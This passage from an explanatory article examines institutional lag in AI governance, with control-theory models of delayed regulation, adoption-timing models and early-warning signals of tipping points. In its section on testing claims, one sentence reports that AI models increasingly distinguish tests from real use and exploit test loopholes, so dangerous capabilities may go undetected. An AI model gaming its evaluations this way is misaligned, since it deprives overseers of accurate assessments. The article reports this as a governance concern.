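# Institutional lag in AI governance: why rules trail deployment, and why tipping points are hard to see in advance

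## What institutional lag, tipping points and early warning mean

Institutional lag in AI governance is the time between a change in artificial intelligence (AI), or in how people use it, and an institutional response that has practical effect. The response may come from a legislature, regulator or court, or from the agencies that retrain workers and pay benefits. Regulatory lag is the part of this delay that concerns binding rules and their enforcement. Many researchers and officials consider the delay itself dangerous, because harm may spread and businesses may come to depend on a technology before any rule is in place. Others think the delay is exaggerated, is useful because it gives lawmakers time to learn, or is harmless wherever existing law applies to AI.

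Arguments about institutional lag usually also involve tipping points and early warnings. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state, often one that is hard to reverse. An early warning is a sign that appears before the system crosses that threshold. If AI development has tipping points, responding late could lead to far more harm than responding equally late to slow, steady change. Institutional lag is much better established than the existence of tipping points in AI development or anyone's ability to see them coming.

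### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The worry that institutions lag behind technology dates back at least to 1922, when the American sociologist William F. Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag". Ogburn distinguished material things, such as machines and factories, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and organisations through which people adjust to them. The material things usually change first, and until the adaptive culture catches up, society is in a state Ogburn called maladjustment.

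Ogburn's main test case was the American law on industrial accidents. Accidents were few on farms and in small workshops, and an injured worker could sue an employer for negligence. Railroads and powered machinery then made accidents more common, while employers gained strong legal defences. They owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. Workmen's compensation, which pays the injured without a lawsuit over fault, spread through most American states only in the 1910s. Ogburn dated the need for it to 1850–70 and its arrival to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. At the accident rates of the 1910s, some 300,000 men would have died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Ogburn thought employers would have prevented many of these deaths, though not all, if compensation laws had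 made them pay for accidents.

The end date in this calculation is fairly firm because statutes carry dates, but the start date is less certain. Ogburn had no early accident statistics, so he inferred it from the growth of industry, and choosing it also meant judging when the law *ought* to have changed. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later objected that such judgments were being presented as statements about a sequence in time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's persistence, attributes the idea's appeal to this mixture, which let social scientists criticise society while appearing to measure it. An encyclopedia article, *Cultural Lag*, adds that parts of a culture can change at different rates, and fit together badly, without any of them being "behind". The same objections apply to AI, where anyone who states a lag in years has chosen a start date, and often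 an end date too, since a law such as the EU AI Act takes effect in stages.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a different difficulty in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, would arise even if legislatures acted quickly. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible and decisions decentralised, so that people could learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

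The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. The business writer Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) made the case more fully. In it, Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, argued that the gap was widening because technologies such as computing and DNA sequencing had improved exponentially for decades, while American legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react. One of his examples is an air-pollution statute in which Congress tied compliance requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard.

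The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma seem to differ in one important respect, although Adam Thierer, a policy researcher, argued in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) that the dilemma is largely the pacing problem restated. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it would still not know what to write in the law. Faster procedure helps with the pacing problem and better foresight helps with the dilemma, and a government can have either one without the other.

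*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) objects more bluntly, tracing part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society as an outside force. The objection has some weight, because public research money, liability law and government purchasing all influence which products companies build, which makes the pace of technology partly a result of policy. But it doesn't refute the narrower observation that the first effective rule about a product comes some time after the product has spread, whatever set the product's pace.

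### The stages of a lag

Measuring such a delay requires defining where it begins and ends. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) offers a usable scheme. Shaoshan Liu directs work on embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, at a research institute in Shenzhen. Liu designed the scheme for that field and its effects on workers, but little in it depends on robots.

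Liu separates three lags. *Observational lag* lasts until a deployment and its effects become reliably visible. *Institutional lag*, which Liu defines narrowly, runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people who bear them. Liu calls the three together "governance lag". More commonly, "institutional lag" refers to the whole delay, and Liu's middle stage is the response stage within it.

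A response is substantive, and ends the lag, if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme, or delivers material support. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count.

Suppose a country's insurers hand their household claims to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Date | Event | Effect on the count |
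|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | AI agents take over most claims; human claims handlers keep their jobs but lose hours | The clock starts |
| October 2027 | A minister promises action | None |
| March 2028 | A national survey confirms the fall in hours | Observational lag ends after 14 months |
| June 2028 | The insurance regulator begins a preliminary consultation | None |
| January 2029 | The regulator opens a formal review | Response stage ends, on Liu's test, 10 months after the survey |
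| January 2030 | A binding rule takes effect: a person must check every refused claim | Regulatory lag ends, 36 months after the change |
| September 2030 | The first retraining grants reach claims handlers | Distributive lag ends, 30 months after the survey |

The unemployment figures show no effect during the first 14 months because nobody has lost a job. Liu expects this to be typical because employment statistics generally record whether people have work, not which tasks they do. The stages also overlap. Here, the response stage and the distributive lag both start with the survey, so adding the three lags would count some months twice.

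The lag was two years on Liu's test, which counts opening a formal review as a substantive response. But a review changes nothing for a customer whose claim was refused. If the response must have practical effect, the lag was three years for customers and three years and eight months for the claims handlers. Two researchers could therefore honestly publish very different figures for this country.

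Liu points out that a government may react quickly to the deployments it can see and still lag badly if reporting covers only a small share of all deployments. If the survey had left out small insurers, their claims handlers might have waited even longer, and no published figure would have shown the delay.

### Tipping points and warnings on a motorway

Motorway traffic is an everyday example of tipping. As more cars join, the average speed falls only a little, until the road is so full that when one driver brakes lightly, each driver behind brakes harder than the one in front, and the traffic stops. The jam outlasts its cause, so removing a few cars does not immediately restore the flow. No driver in the jam could identify which car made the road too full.

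Sensors can count the cars and a roadside sign can warn drivers further back. How much the warning helps depends on its lead time (the interval between the warning and the event) and on what drivers can still do. Even an accurate sign is almost useless if it stands just past the last exit, because drivers can no longer leave the road. Some motorways also lower the speed limit automatically once traffic passes a set level. Traffic passing that level is a trigger, meaning an observation that sets off a response agreed in advance, with no further decision needed.

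The comparison with traffic makes AI governance look easier than it is. Traffic engineers have seen many jams form and know roughly how full a road can get before one starts. A threshold in AI development might come only once, and there is no agreement on what to measure. Some systems also tip because conditions change too much and others because conditions change too fast, so a measure that gives warning in one case may not work in another.

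### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the evidence dilemma: AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and drew on more than 100 experts. It warns that policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

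It resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change before anyone understood it. Here, a premature rule can also become hard to change, so the case for waiting is stronger than advocates of fast regulation usually acknowledge.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma. The General Assembly created this panel of 40 scientists and experts in 2025, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel says that governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but that the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late to act on. It concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable" and lists possible remedies, including more realistic tests, methods for examining what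 happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

These two findings are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first project and co-chairs the second, and the panel cites the safety report when it states the dilemma. Even if many experts endorse a description of the dilemma, their endorsement does not establish how often evidence has actually come too late.

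To illustrate AI's speed, the panel notes that the internet took about 15 years to reach a billion users, and that the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. These figures count up to different numbers of users. The panel also reports that conversational AI has more than a billion weekly users, which allows a fairer comparison. The internet took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while conversational AI took less than four years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is still a large difference. Evidence about the remedies is also lacking. The United Nations panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

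### Three claims that evidence can test

People who warn about institutional lag in AI often run three claims together.

1. **Delay destabilises.** A late or badly timed response can let a disturbance grow or swing out of control.
2. **Some thresholds are visible only afterwards.** Developers or societies may cross them before anyone recognises them.
3. **Warnings can buy usable time.** Better observation can bring the response forward far enough to matter.

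The claim that lag is destabilising goes well beyond Ogburn. In the decades without workmen's compensation, delay mainly prolonged avoidable suffering. The harm mounted each year, but the system did not break down, even though the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn* calls cultural lag a "period of disequilibrium". Mounting harm is not enough to show stability risk, which is the danger that a delayed response amplifies a disturbance it should have damped. Liu makes this stronger claim, calling governance lag a "risk multiplier", and mentions Weimar Germany, where unemployment rose from nearly 1.3 million in mid-1929 to over 6 million less than three years later. Liu also concedes that war, fiscal limits and political conflict contributed to such breakdowns, and offers the historical cases as illustrations without predictive force. Better support would come from cases, or well-grounded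 models, in which the same response made things worse because it came later. Cases in which delay did little harm, or led to better rules, would count against the claim.

A threshold supports the claim that tipping points are hard to see in advance if the measurements available at the time could not show it, but not if people noticed it and ignored it. Hindsight is the main difficulty in judging this, because after a crisis it is easy to find somebody who saw it coming and just as easy to say that nobody could have. The evidence to look for is therefore forecasts and test results dated before the threshold. Even test results could miss a threshold, because, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

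A warning is usable if its lead time exceeds the time institutions need to decide on a response and put it into effect. In the imaginary insurance case, 22 months passed between the survey and the binding rule. If officials had received a reliable warning a year before the insurers switched, the same procedure would have produced the rule in November 2027, ten months after the switch. Triggers are meant to shorten the time spent deciding. For warehouses, Liu suggests an automatic review when the operating hours of autonomous systems rise by more than 20% within a year while worker hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu has not validated these numbers, and a review would only begin the response.

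The claims about thresholds and warnings are also in tension. If a threshold is invisible until someone has crossed it, no system can give advance warning of it, and governments would have to prepare their response without knowing when they will need it.

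## Mathematical models of delayed control

The claim that delay destabilises a system can be stated exactly in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a target. A thermostat and a central bank both compare a measurement with a target and act to reduce the difference. If the measurement is old, they respond to conditions that no longer exist.

### Correcting an old deviation

Let x(t) be the distance between some quantity and its target at time t. Suppose a regulator pushes back in proportion to the deviation of d months earlier:

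x′(t) = −k x(t − d)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the deviation changes, and k is the strength of the correction. With no delay, the deviation shrinks smoothly to zero. With a long delay, the regulator keeps correcting after the deviation is gone, because the readings still show the earlier deviation.

Suppose the deviation has stood at 100 for some time and k is 0.5 per month, so the regulator starts by removing 50 units a month. If the delay is four months, the deviation reaches zero after two months, but the regulator still sees 100 and keeps removing 50 a month until month four. The deviation falls to −150 by month six, then rises to about +208 roughly seven months after that. If the delay is only two months, the deviation falls to −50, then rises to +24, and the swings die out.

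In general, the system settles only if k × d is below π/2, or about 1.57. The product is 2 in the four-month case and 1 in the two-month case. At the boundary, the deviation repeats the same wave forever. The slope of a sine wave with angular speed ω is −ω times its height a quarter of a cycle earlier. Such a wave therefore satisfies the equation if k = ω and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωd = π/2. Together, these conditions give kd = π/2. Itkin (2026) proves the same limit in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*.

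A slow regulator can therefore keep the system stable by responding gently, since halving k doubles the delay the system can tolerate. In some systems, delay even helps. Atay (1997), in *Stability, Feedback, and delays*, analysed a system whose feedback could stabilise it only when delayed. Intuitively, pushing a frictionless swing in proportion to its present position never brings it to rest, but the same push applied slightly late can slow it down.

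### Correcting something that grows

Gentleness stops being an option if the problem grows by itself at a rate a:

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − d)

The correction must now be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed a. But k also has an upper limit, because too strong a correction based on old readings overshoots. The range between these limits narrows as the delay lengthens and vanishes when a × d reaches 1.

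To see why, set k equal to a, which is just enough to hold a constant deviation in place. Suppose the deviation then rises by one unit a month. The regulator's reading is d units too low, so the correction falls short by a × d units a month. If a × d equals 1, the shortfall is one unit a month, which is enough to sustain the rise that caused it. A weaker correction fails to stop the growth and a stronger one causes growing swings, so no choice of k stabilizes the system.

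Substituting a solution of the form e^(λt) gives λ = a − k e^(−λd). At the threshold where swings begin to grow, λ = iω, so a = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd), which gives tan(ωd) = ω/a. Between 0 and π/2, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle, so a solution in that range exists only if a × d is below 1. The strongest usable correction is then k = a/cos(ωd).

A quantity growing at rate a doubles every 0.693/a months, so the delay must stay below about 1.44 doubling times. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. For anything growing that fast, the limit on the delay is about 5.2 months.

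| Delay | a × d | Corrections that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 months | 0.25 | 1 to 5.7 times the growth rate |
| 2.6 months | 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 times the growth rate |
| 4.7 months | 0.9 | 1 to 1.17 times the growth rate |
| 5.2 months or more | 1 or more | None |

By this formula, a regulator with the 22-month delay from the imaginary insurance case could control only something that takes more than about 15 months to double.

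These figures are illustrative, and 5.2 months is not a deadline for legislators. Capability and harm can change at different rates. Models may complete longer tasks while accidents stay flat, or accidents may jump when companies connect existing models to something important. The equation also leaves out prediction and fixed rules. A regulator who knows the growth rate and knows that a reading is five months old can estimate the present value and act on that, and an accurate enough forecast removes the limit. Fixed rules, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a stated test, apply without anyone first measuring how fast the problem has grown. In practice, growth also eventually slows, and regulators rarely adjust their pressure month by month.

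Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the lag more simply, as an inequality in which the interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess and respond to them. They add that safeguards may still work under this condition, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and developers can postpone deployment until a response is ready.

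### A simulated institution that punishes late

Itkin, an independent researcher, also tested whether delay alone could destabilise a population that reacts to enforcement. The simulation had 240 agents, simple decision-making programs, arranged in six loosely connected communities of 40. At every step each agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brought the highest reward unless the institution punished it. The institution averaged all the agents' behaviour into an alarm level, and it punished more often when the level from several steps earlier was high.

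Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents chose actions at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule and had no memory, so they exploited the system whenever the alarm was low. Learning agents kept a running estimate of the reward for each action in each situation, taking past punishments into account. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times, with 500 steps per run. Itkin called a run "runaway" if the radical share rose above 40% at any point in the second half.

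| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Learning agents | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% runaway | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| 20 | 0% | 66% | 96% |

The reactive agents became unstable abruptly as the delay grew. With a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were stable, but with three steps, 62% were runaway. The learning agents deteriorated gradually. Itkin attributes the difference to memory, because an agent that remembers being punished does not rush to exploit every quiet period. The delay could not affect the fixed agents, because they ignored the alarm.

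"Runaway" is too strong a word for what happened. The radical share swung widely but within bounds, and in the second half of these runs it never averaged more than 30%. The runaway rates also depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 40% to 50% lowers the rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps from 96% to 64%.

The results also depended on how sharply the institution responded. At a delay of 15 steps, learning agents ran away in 16% of runs under the most gradual response and 64% under the most abrupt. When Itkin let the institution learn as well in a smaller exploratory test, runaway fell from 32% to 20% of runs and milder oscillation rose from 32% to 40%, but 50 runs are too few to rule out chance.

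The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism can occur outside a simple equation, but weak evidence about AI regulators. A step has no length in days, so the jump between two and three steps cannot be converted into a safe delay for any agency. The mechanism also needs a closed loop in which enforcement loosens when the alarm falls and the regulated parties quickly exploit this. Content moderation on a social platform may work like that, but a statute generally doesn't, because it stays in force when public concern fades. AI companies have lawyers and institutional memory, which makes them more like the learning agents than the reactive ones. They can also lobby and plan ahead, which no agent in the simulation could do.

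### When the cost of delay multiplies

Delay can do harm even when it doesn't cause oscillations. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that when a risk spreads quickly and exponentially, the costs of postponing action are "often multiplicative", while the costs of acting early are "often linear and additive". Waiting for complete information could then cost orders of magnitude more than acting on partial information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, even though officials know least at that point. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken with time, because late measures may no longer work.

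In a hypothetical example, a flaw in a widely shared AI model has reached 10 companies, and the number doubles every month. Each affected company loses $100,000. Restricting the model for six months would cost $12 million and stop the spread at 10 companies. If the regulator waits six months for certainty, the flaw reaches 640 companies, and the extra 630 lose $63 million, more than five times the cost of acting early.

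Now suppose that only 80 companies use the model. The flaw spreads just as fast until it has reached all of them, but waiting costs $7 million, which is less than the restriction costs. Or suppose that 640 companies are exposed, but there is only a 10% chance that the flaw is real. The expected cost of waiting is then $6.3 million, about half the cost of the restriction. Fast doubling therefore justifies the restriction only if enough companies are exposed and the warning is reliable enough (with 640 companies, at least 19% likely to be right).

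Kolt and colleagues partly anticipate this. They make the degree of connection between AI systems and other systems a central consideration, and they claim only that cost-benefit analysis can support precaution "in certain cases". The claim that the costs of early action only add up needs more qualification. Their example of early action is requiring extra guardrails after the interim results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The costs of those guardrails probably do just add up. But if a rule holds back a product whose benefits are doubling, the forgone benefits multiply too, and a rule that locks in a bad technical standard may become more costly as more companies build around it.

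### The value of waiting

Will Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that when technology pulls further ahead of the law (the pacing problem), the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that holds land and a building permit can build now or later, and that choice is worth money when the future is uncertain. A regulator can likewise use its power now or keep it in reserve. Passing a rule gives up that flexibility, so the rule's immediate net benefit must exceed the value of keeping the option open.

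Suppose a new AI product has a 50% chance of being harmful. If it is, it does 100 units of damage a year for two years. A rule would prevent the damage but reduce benefits by 40 units a year whether or not the product is harmful, and it could not be repealed. A year of use would show whether the product is harmful.

- **Act now:** the rule costs 40 in each year, 80 in total.
- **Never act:** the expected damage is half of 200, which is 100.
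- **Wait a year, then decide:** the expected damage in the first year is 50. There is then a 50% chance that the regulator needs the rule for the second year, at an expected cost of 20. The total is 70.

Waiting is the best choice, even though acting now would be better than never acting. A regulator who considered only whether the rule beats having no rule would have passed it too soon. But changing the assumptions one at a time shows that the advantage of waiting is fragile.

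| Assumption | Act now | Wait a year | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 80 | 70 | Waiting |
| The regulator can repeal the rule after a year, and the truth emerges even while it is in force | 60 | 70 | Acting |
| Nobody can stop the damage once the product is in use | 80 | 100 | Acting |
| The year of waiting teaches the regulator nothing | 80 | 90 | Acting |

Rinehart gives no numbers, but answers the objection that AI's risks leave no time to wait. Rinehart argues that regulators already have robust tools, such as consumer-protection and product-recall powers, so waiting to pass a new statute does not leave AI ungoverned. For existential risks, Rinehart prioritizes detection over prevention. In the example, this works only if detection comes while the damage can still be stopped. Rinehart also concedes that the regulator's flexibility creates legal uncertainty for companies,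 a drawback of waiting that the example leaves out.

### Which step is hard to reverse

Economists have used the same reasoning to recommend almost the opposite policy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, waiting means using the technology in fewer industries while society learns, and unregulated companies will not wait long enough because they bear only part of the damage. Rinehart's regulator delays a rule that is hard to undo, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's planner delays adoption that is hard to undo, which in practice requires an early rule.

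In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that a disaster will reveal the new technology to be harmful, and some of the sectors already using it will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one will ever occur. In the numerical example, this probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to occur takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later.

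Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. They assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that half of the sectors using the new one could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth increases the possible damage, and it makes a short delay matter less because so much of the benefit lies in the distant future.

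The result depends on the damage being greater than what the technology produces, and the example assumes damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the damage is smaller than the output, adoption should be faster when growth is faster, though still in stages. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are, so the 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. They also favour treating sectors differently, for instance by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while barring the riskiest from adopting until a set date.

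Their assumption about learning matters just as much, because delay helps only if it produces knowledge or avoids lock-in. In their model, evidence arrives with time, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance of also doing damage of 25 in each. Without learning, adoption just breaks even on average. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully at once, learn whether AI does the damage, and stop if it does, for an expected gain of 6. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption has an expected gain of zero, and the best choice in Gans's model is to adopt halfway, for an expected gain of 1.5.

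AI probably involves both kinds of learning, since laboratory tests reveal some dangers and others appear only once millions of people use a product. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in a model where scaling up cannot be reversed. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far a company may scale up in each period, and the cap rises as reassuring evidence arrives. Writing in June 2026, they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

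However, the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model resets the cap every period using the latest information, so the model omits the response stage of institutional lag. A government that needs two years to revise a cap would have to commit to one before the evidence came in. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two such commitments, a ceiling on the monthly chance of irreversibly losing control of AI and a 12-month limit on how long safety measures may delay development. Whether a developer can keep both depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, which rests on one forecasting group's judgments, the commitments become incompatible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Pausing would still carry risk, because models already in use would remain dangerous while the research continued.

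## Mathematical models of tipping points and of statistical warning signs

Models of delayed control assume that the target always exists. Late corrections may make the system swing around it, but a gentler or quicker regulator could still bring the system back. In models of tipping, the state in which a system has been resting may disappear, or the system may fail to stay in it. Whether the data show warning signs beforehand depends on how the tipping happens.

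### Drift, shocks and the way back

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a study of abrupt climate change, distinguishes three kinds of tipping. In *bifurcation-induced* tipping, conditions drift slowly until they reach a point, the bifurcation, where the system's resting state vanishes or becomes unstable. In *noise-induced* tipping, the resting state survives, but a random shock throws the system out of it. In *rate-induced* tipping, the resting state also survives but moves too fast for the system to follow. A real event can combine all three.

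An equation from a review by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, shows how drift and shocks work:

x′ = x − x³ + c

Here x is the state of the system and c is the outside conditions. The system rests wherever x′ is zero. If c is between −0.385 and 0.385, there are two stable resting states with a dividing point between them. A system below the dividing point moves to the lower state, and one above it moves to the upper state. Outside that range, there is only one resting state.

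| Conditions c | Lower resting state | Dividing point | Upper resting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.32 | none | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

Suppose c starts at −1 and rises slowly. The system follows the lower state from −1.32 up to −0.58. Then the lower state meets the dividing point, both vanish, and the system jumps to 1.15. Returning c to 0.3 does not undo the jump, because the upper state still exists there and the system stays near 1.13. The system returns to the lower state only when c falls to −0.385. Ecologists and physicists call this path dependence hysteresis.

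The imaginary insurers who handed their claims to AI agents could end up in such a position. Once they stop training claims handlers, a rise in the price of the agents might not bring the handlers back, since few experienced people would remain to teach new ones. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models a similar process in which people learn only by practising and learn faster if they already have some skill. With the AI switched off, a population with half of its full skill relearns about 25 times as fast as one with none. The model therefore has two stable states, full skill without delegation and almost no skill with full delegation. In the paper's simulations, skill collapses once AI reaches roughly 85% of expert performance. That threshold is much less certain than the mechanism, because the paper fits the rate of forgetting in each field to a single measurement and,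 for pilots, treats a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill.

A system can avoid the jump even after conditions cross a tipping point, provided they return quickly enough. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of warning methods by researchers at the University of Exeter, describes such cases as "safe overshoots". In the equation above, if the system rests at −0.58 when c suddenly rises to 0.40, it moves away slowly at first, and it still returns to the lower state if c is brought back to 0.3 within about 7.6 time units. If c rises to 0.5 instead, the limit is about 1.7 time units. A response that is fast enough for a small overshoot can therefore be too late for a larger one.

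Shocks can tip the same system without any drift. At c = 0, a shock must push the system up by 1 to carry it past the dividing point. At c = 0.3, a push of 0.45 is enough. Drift makes the system easier to tip well before its resting state disappears, so the date of the jump depends partly on chance.

### When speed alone tips the system

For rate-induced tipping, Ashwin and colleagues use a different equation:

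x′ = (x + L)² − m

L is an outside condition and m is a positive constant. For every fixed value of L, the system has a stable resting state at x = −L − √m, so no level of L is dangerous in itself.

Now let L rise steadily at a rate r. The resting state moves downward at the same rate, and the system has to chase it. Substituting y = x + L shows whether it can keep up, because y measures the system's position relative to the moving state. Since L grows at rate r,

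y′ = y² − m + r

The system keeps pace if y can settle at a constant value, which requires y² = m − r. If r is below m, y settles at −√(m − r), and the system follows its resting state at a fixed distance. If r is above m, y′ is positive whatever y is, so y never settles and x eventually grows without bound. This happens because the squared term in the original equation cannot be negative, so x can never fall faster than m and cannot keep up with a resting state that does.

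Suppose m = 1 and the system is at rest when L starts to rise. At r = 0.75, the system ends up trailing its resting state by a constant 0.5. At r = 1.2, it runs away after about 6.1 time units, during which L rises by 7.3. The system would not run away if the same rise were spread over ten time units. Halting L during the first 5.1 time units would also prevent the runaway, but halting it later would not. A shock can also lower the highest safe speed. If one has pushed y up to 0.5 when L starts to rise, that speed falls from 1 to 0.75.

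This could be read as a model of institutional lag, in which institutions try to keep up with AI. Slow progress would then leave the rules a constant distance behind the technology, and progress above a critical speed would widen the gap without limit. That conclusion assumes that institutions have a top speed. Ashwin and colleagues also analyse a simpler model, in which the speed of catching up is proportional to the gap. In that model, doubling the pace of change doubles the gap, and the system tips only if the gap exceeds a limit beyond which it cannot recover. It is unclear which model better describes a legislature. Some parliaments act faster when they have fallen far behind, while others may give up on the subject.

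### Why recovery slows before some tipping points

A system close to bifurcation-induced tipping recovers sluggishly from small disturbances, a phenomenon that researchers call critical slowing down. Near a resting state, a small displacement y shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

y′ = −αy

The recovery rate, α, equals 3x² − 1 in the equation with two resting states. At c = 0, α is 2, and a small displacement halves in 0.35 time units. At c = 0.3, α is 0.86, and halving takes 0.81 time units. At the tipping point, α is zero because the resting state has met the dividing point, where nothing pushes the system either way.

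Observers usually cannot push a climate or an economy and time its recovery. They can, however, use the small random shocks that every system receives. Suppose they take readings at regular intervals and a fraction φ of each displacement survives until the next reading. If readings are Δ apart, φ = e^(−αΔ), which approaches 1 as α approaches zero. Then

next displacement = φ × present displacement + new shock

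The correlation between successive readings (their autocorrelation) equals φ, so it rises as recovery slows. The variance V also rises. For a fixed φ, V stays constant from one reading to the next only if V = φ²V + s², where s² is the variance of the new shocks, so V = s²/(1 − φ²). If φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the shocks stay the same size, the variance roughly quadruples.

Analysts compute both quantities over a moving window of data and check whether they keep rising. If they also know the type of bifurcation, they can try to estimate when it will happen. When conditions drift steadily and a resting state vanishes by meeting a dividing point, α² falls in a straight line near the bifurcation, and analysts can extend that line to zero. In a Hopf bifurcation, where the system starts to oscillate, α itself falls in a straight line, so assuming the wrong type gives the wrong date. Du Plessis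 and colleagues add that the drift may reverse or suddenly change speed, for example if another system upstream has tipped.

They also note that the method assumes that conditions drift slowly and consistently towards a bifurcation, that the shocks are small and of a simple kind, and that the data are good and frequent enough to measure recovery. It is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets these assumptions.

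Noise-induced tipping fails the most basic of them. If conditions are constant, the recovery rate is constant, so no warning trend develops before the shock that causes tipping. Rate-induced tipping is less clear-cut. In the model with L, the recovery rate at the resting state is 2√m whatever L is, so a rising L does not weaken the state. Relative to the moving state, though, the recovery rate is 2√(m − r), which falls as the speed approaches its limit. Simulations in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) also gave a mixed result, with variance and autocorrelation increasing, but only some time after the resting state was moving fastest.

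The warning signs can also be reversed. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems whose range of safe states becomes narrower and steeper. These systems recover faster from small shocks, and their variance falls, while a jump becomes more likely. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that other systems slow down without ever tipping. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether a system will jump just from whether it is slowing down.

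### Tests on lakes and beehives

According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, theory gives more reason to expect these signs in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem. In the best-known field test, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to tip a lake's food web. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, expecting them to eat the small fish and so change the plankton and algae further down the food chain. A nearby lake, where bass already dominated, served as a comparison. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the pigment in algae, every five minutes.

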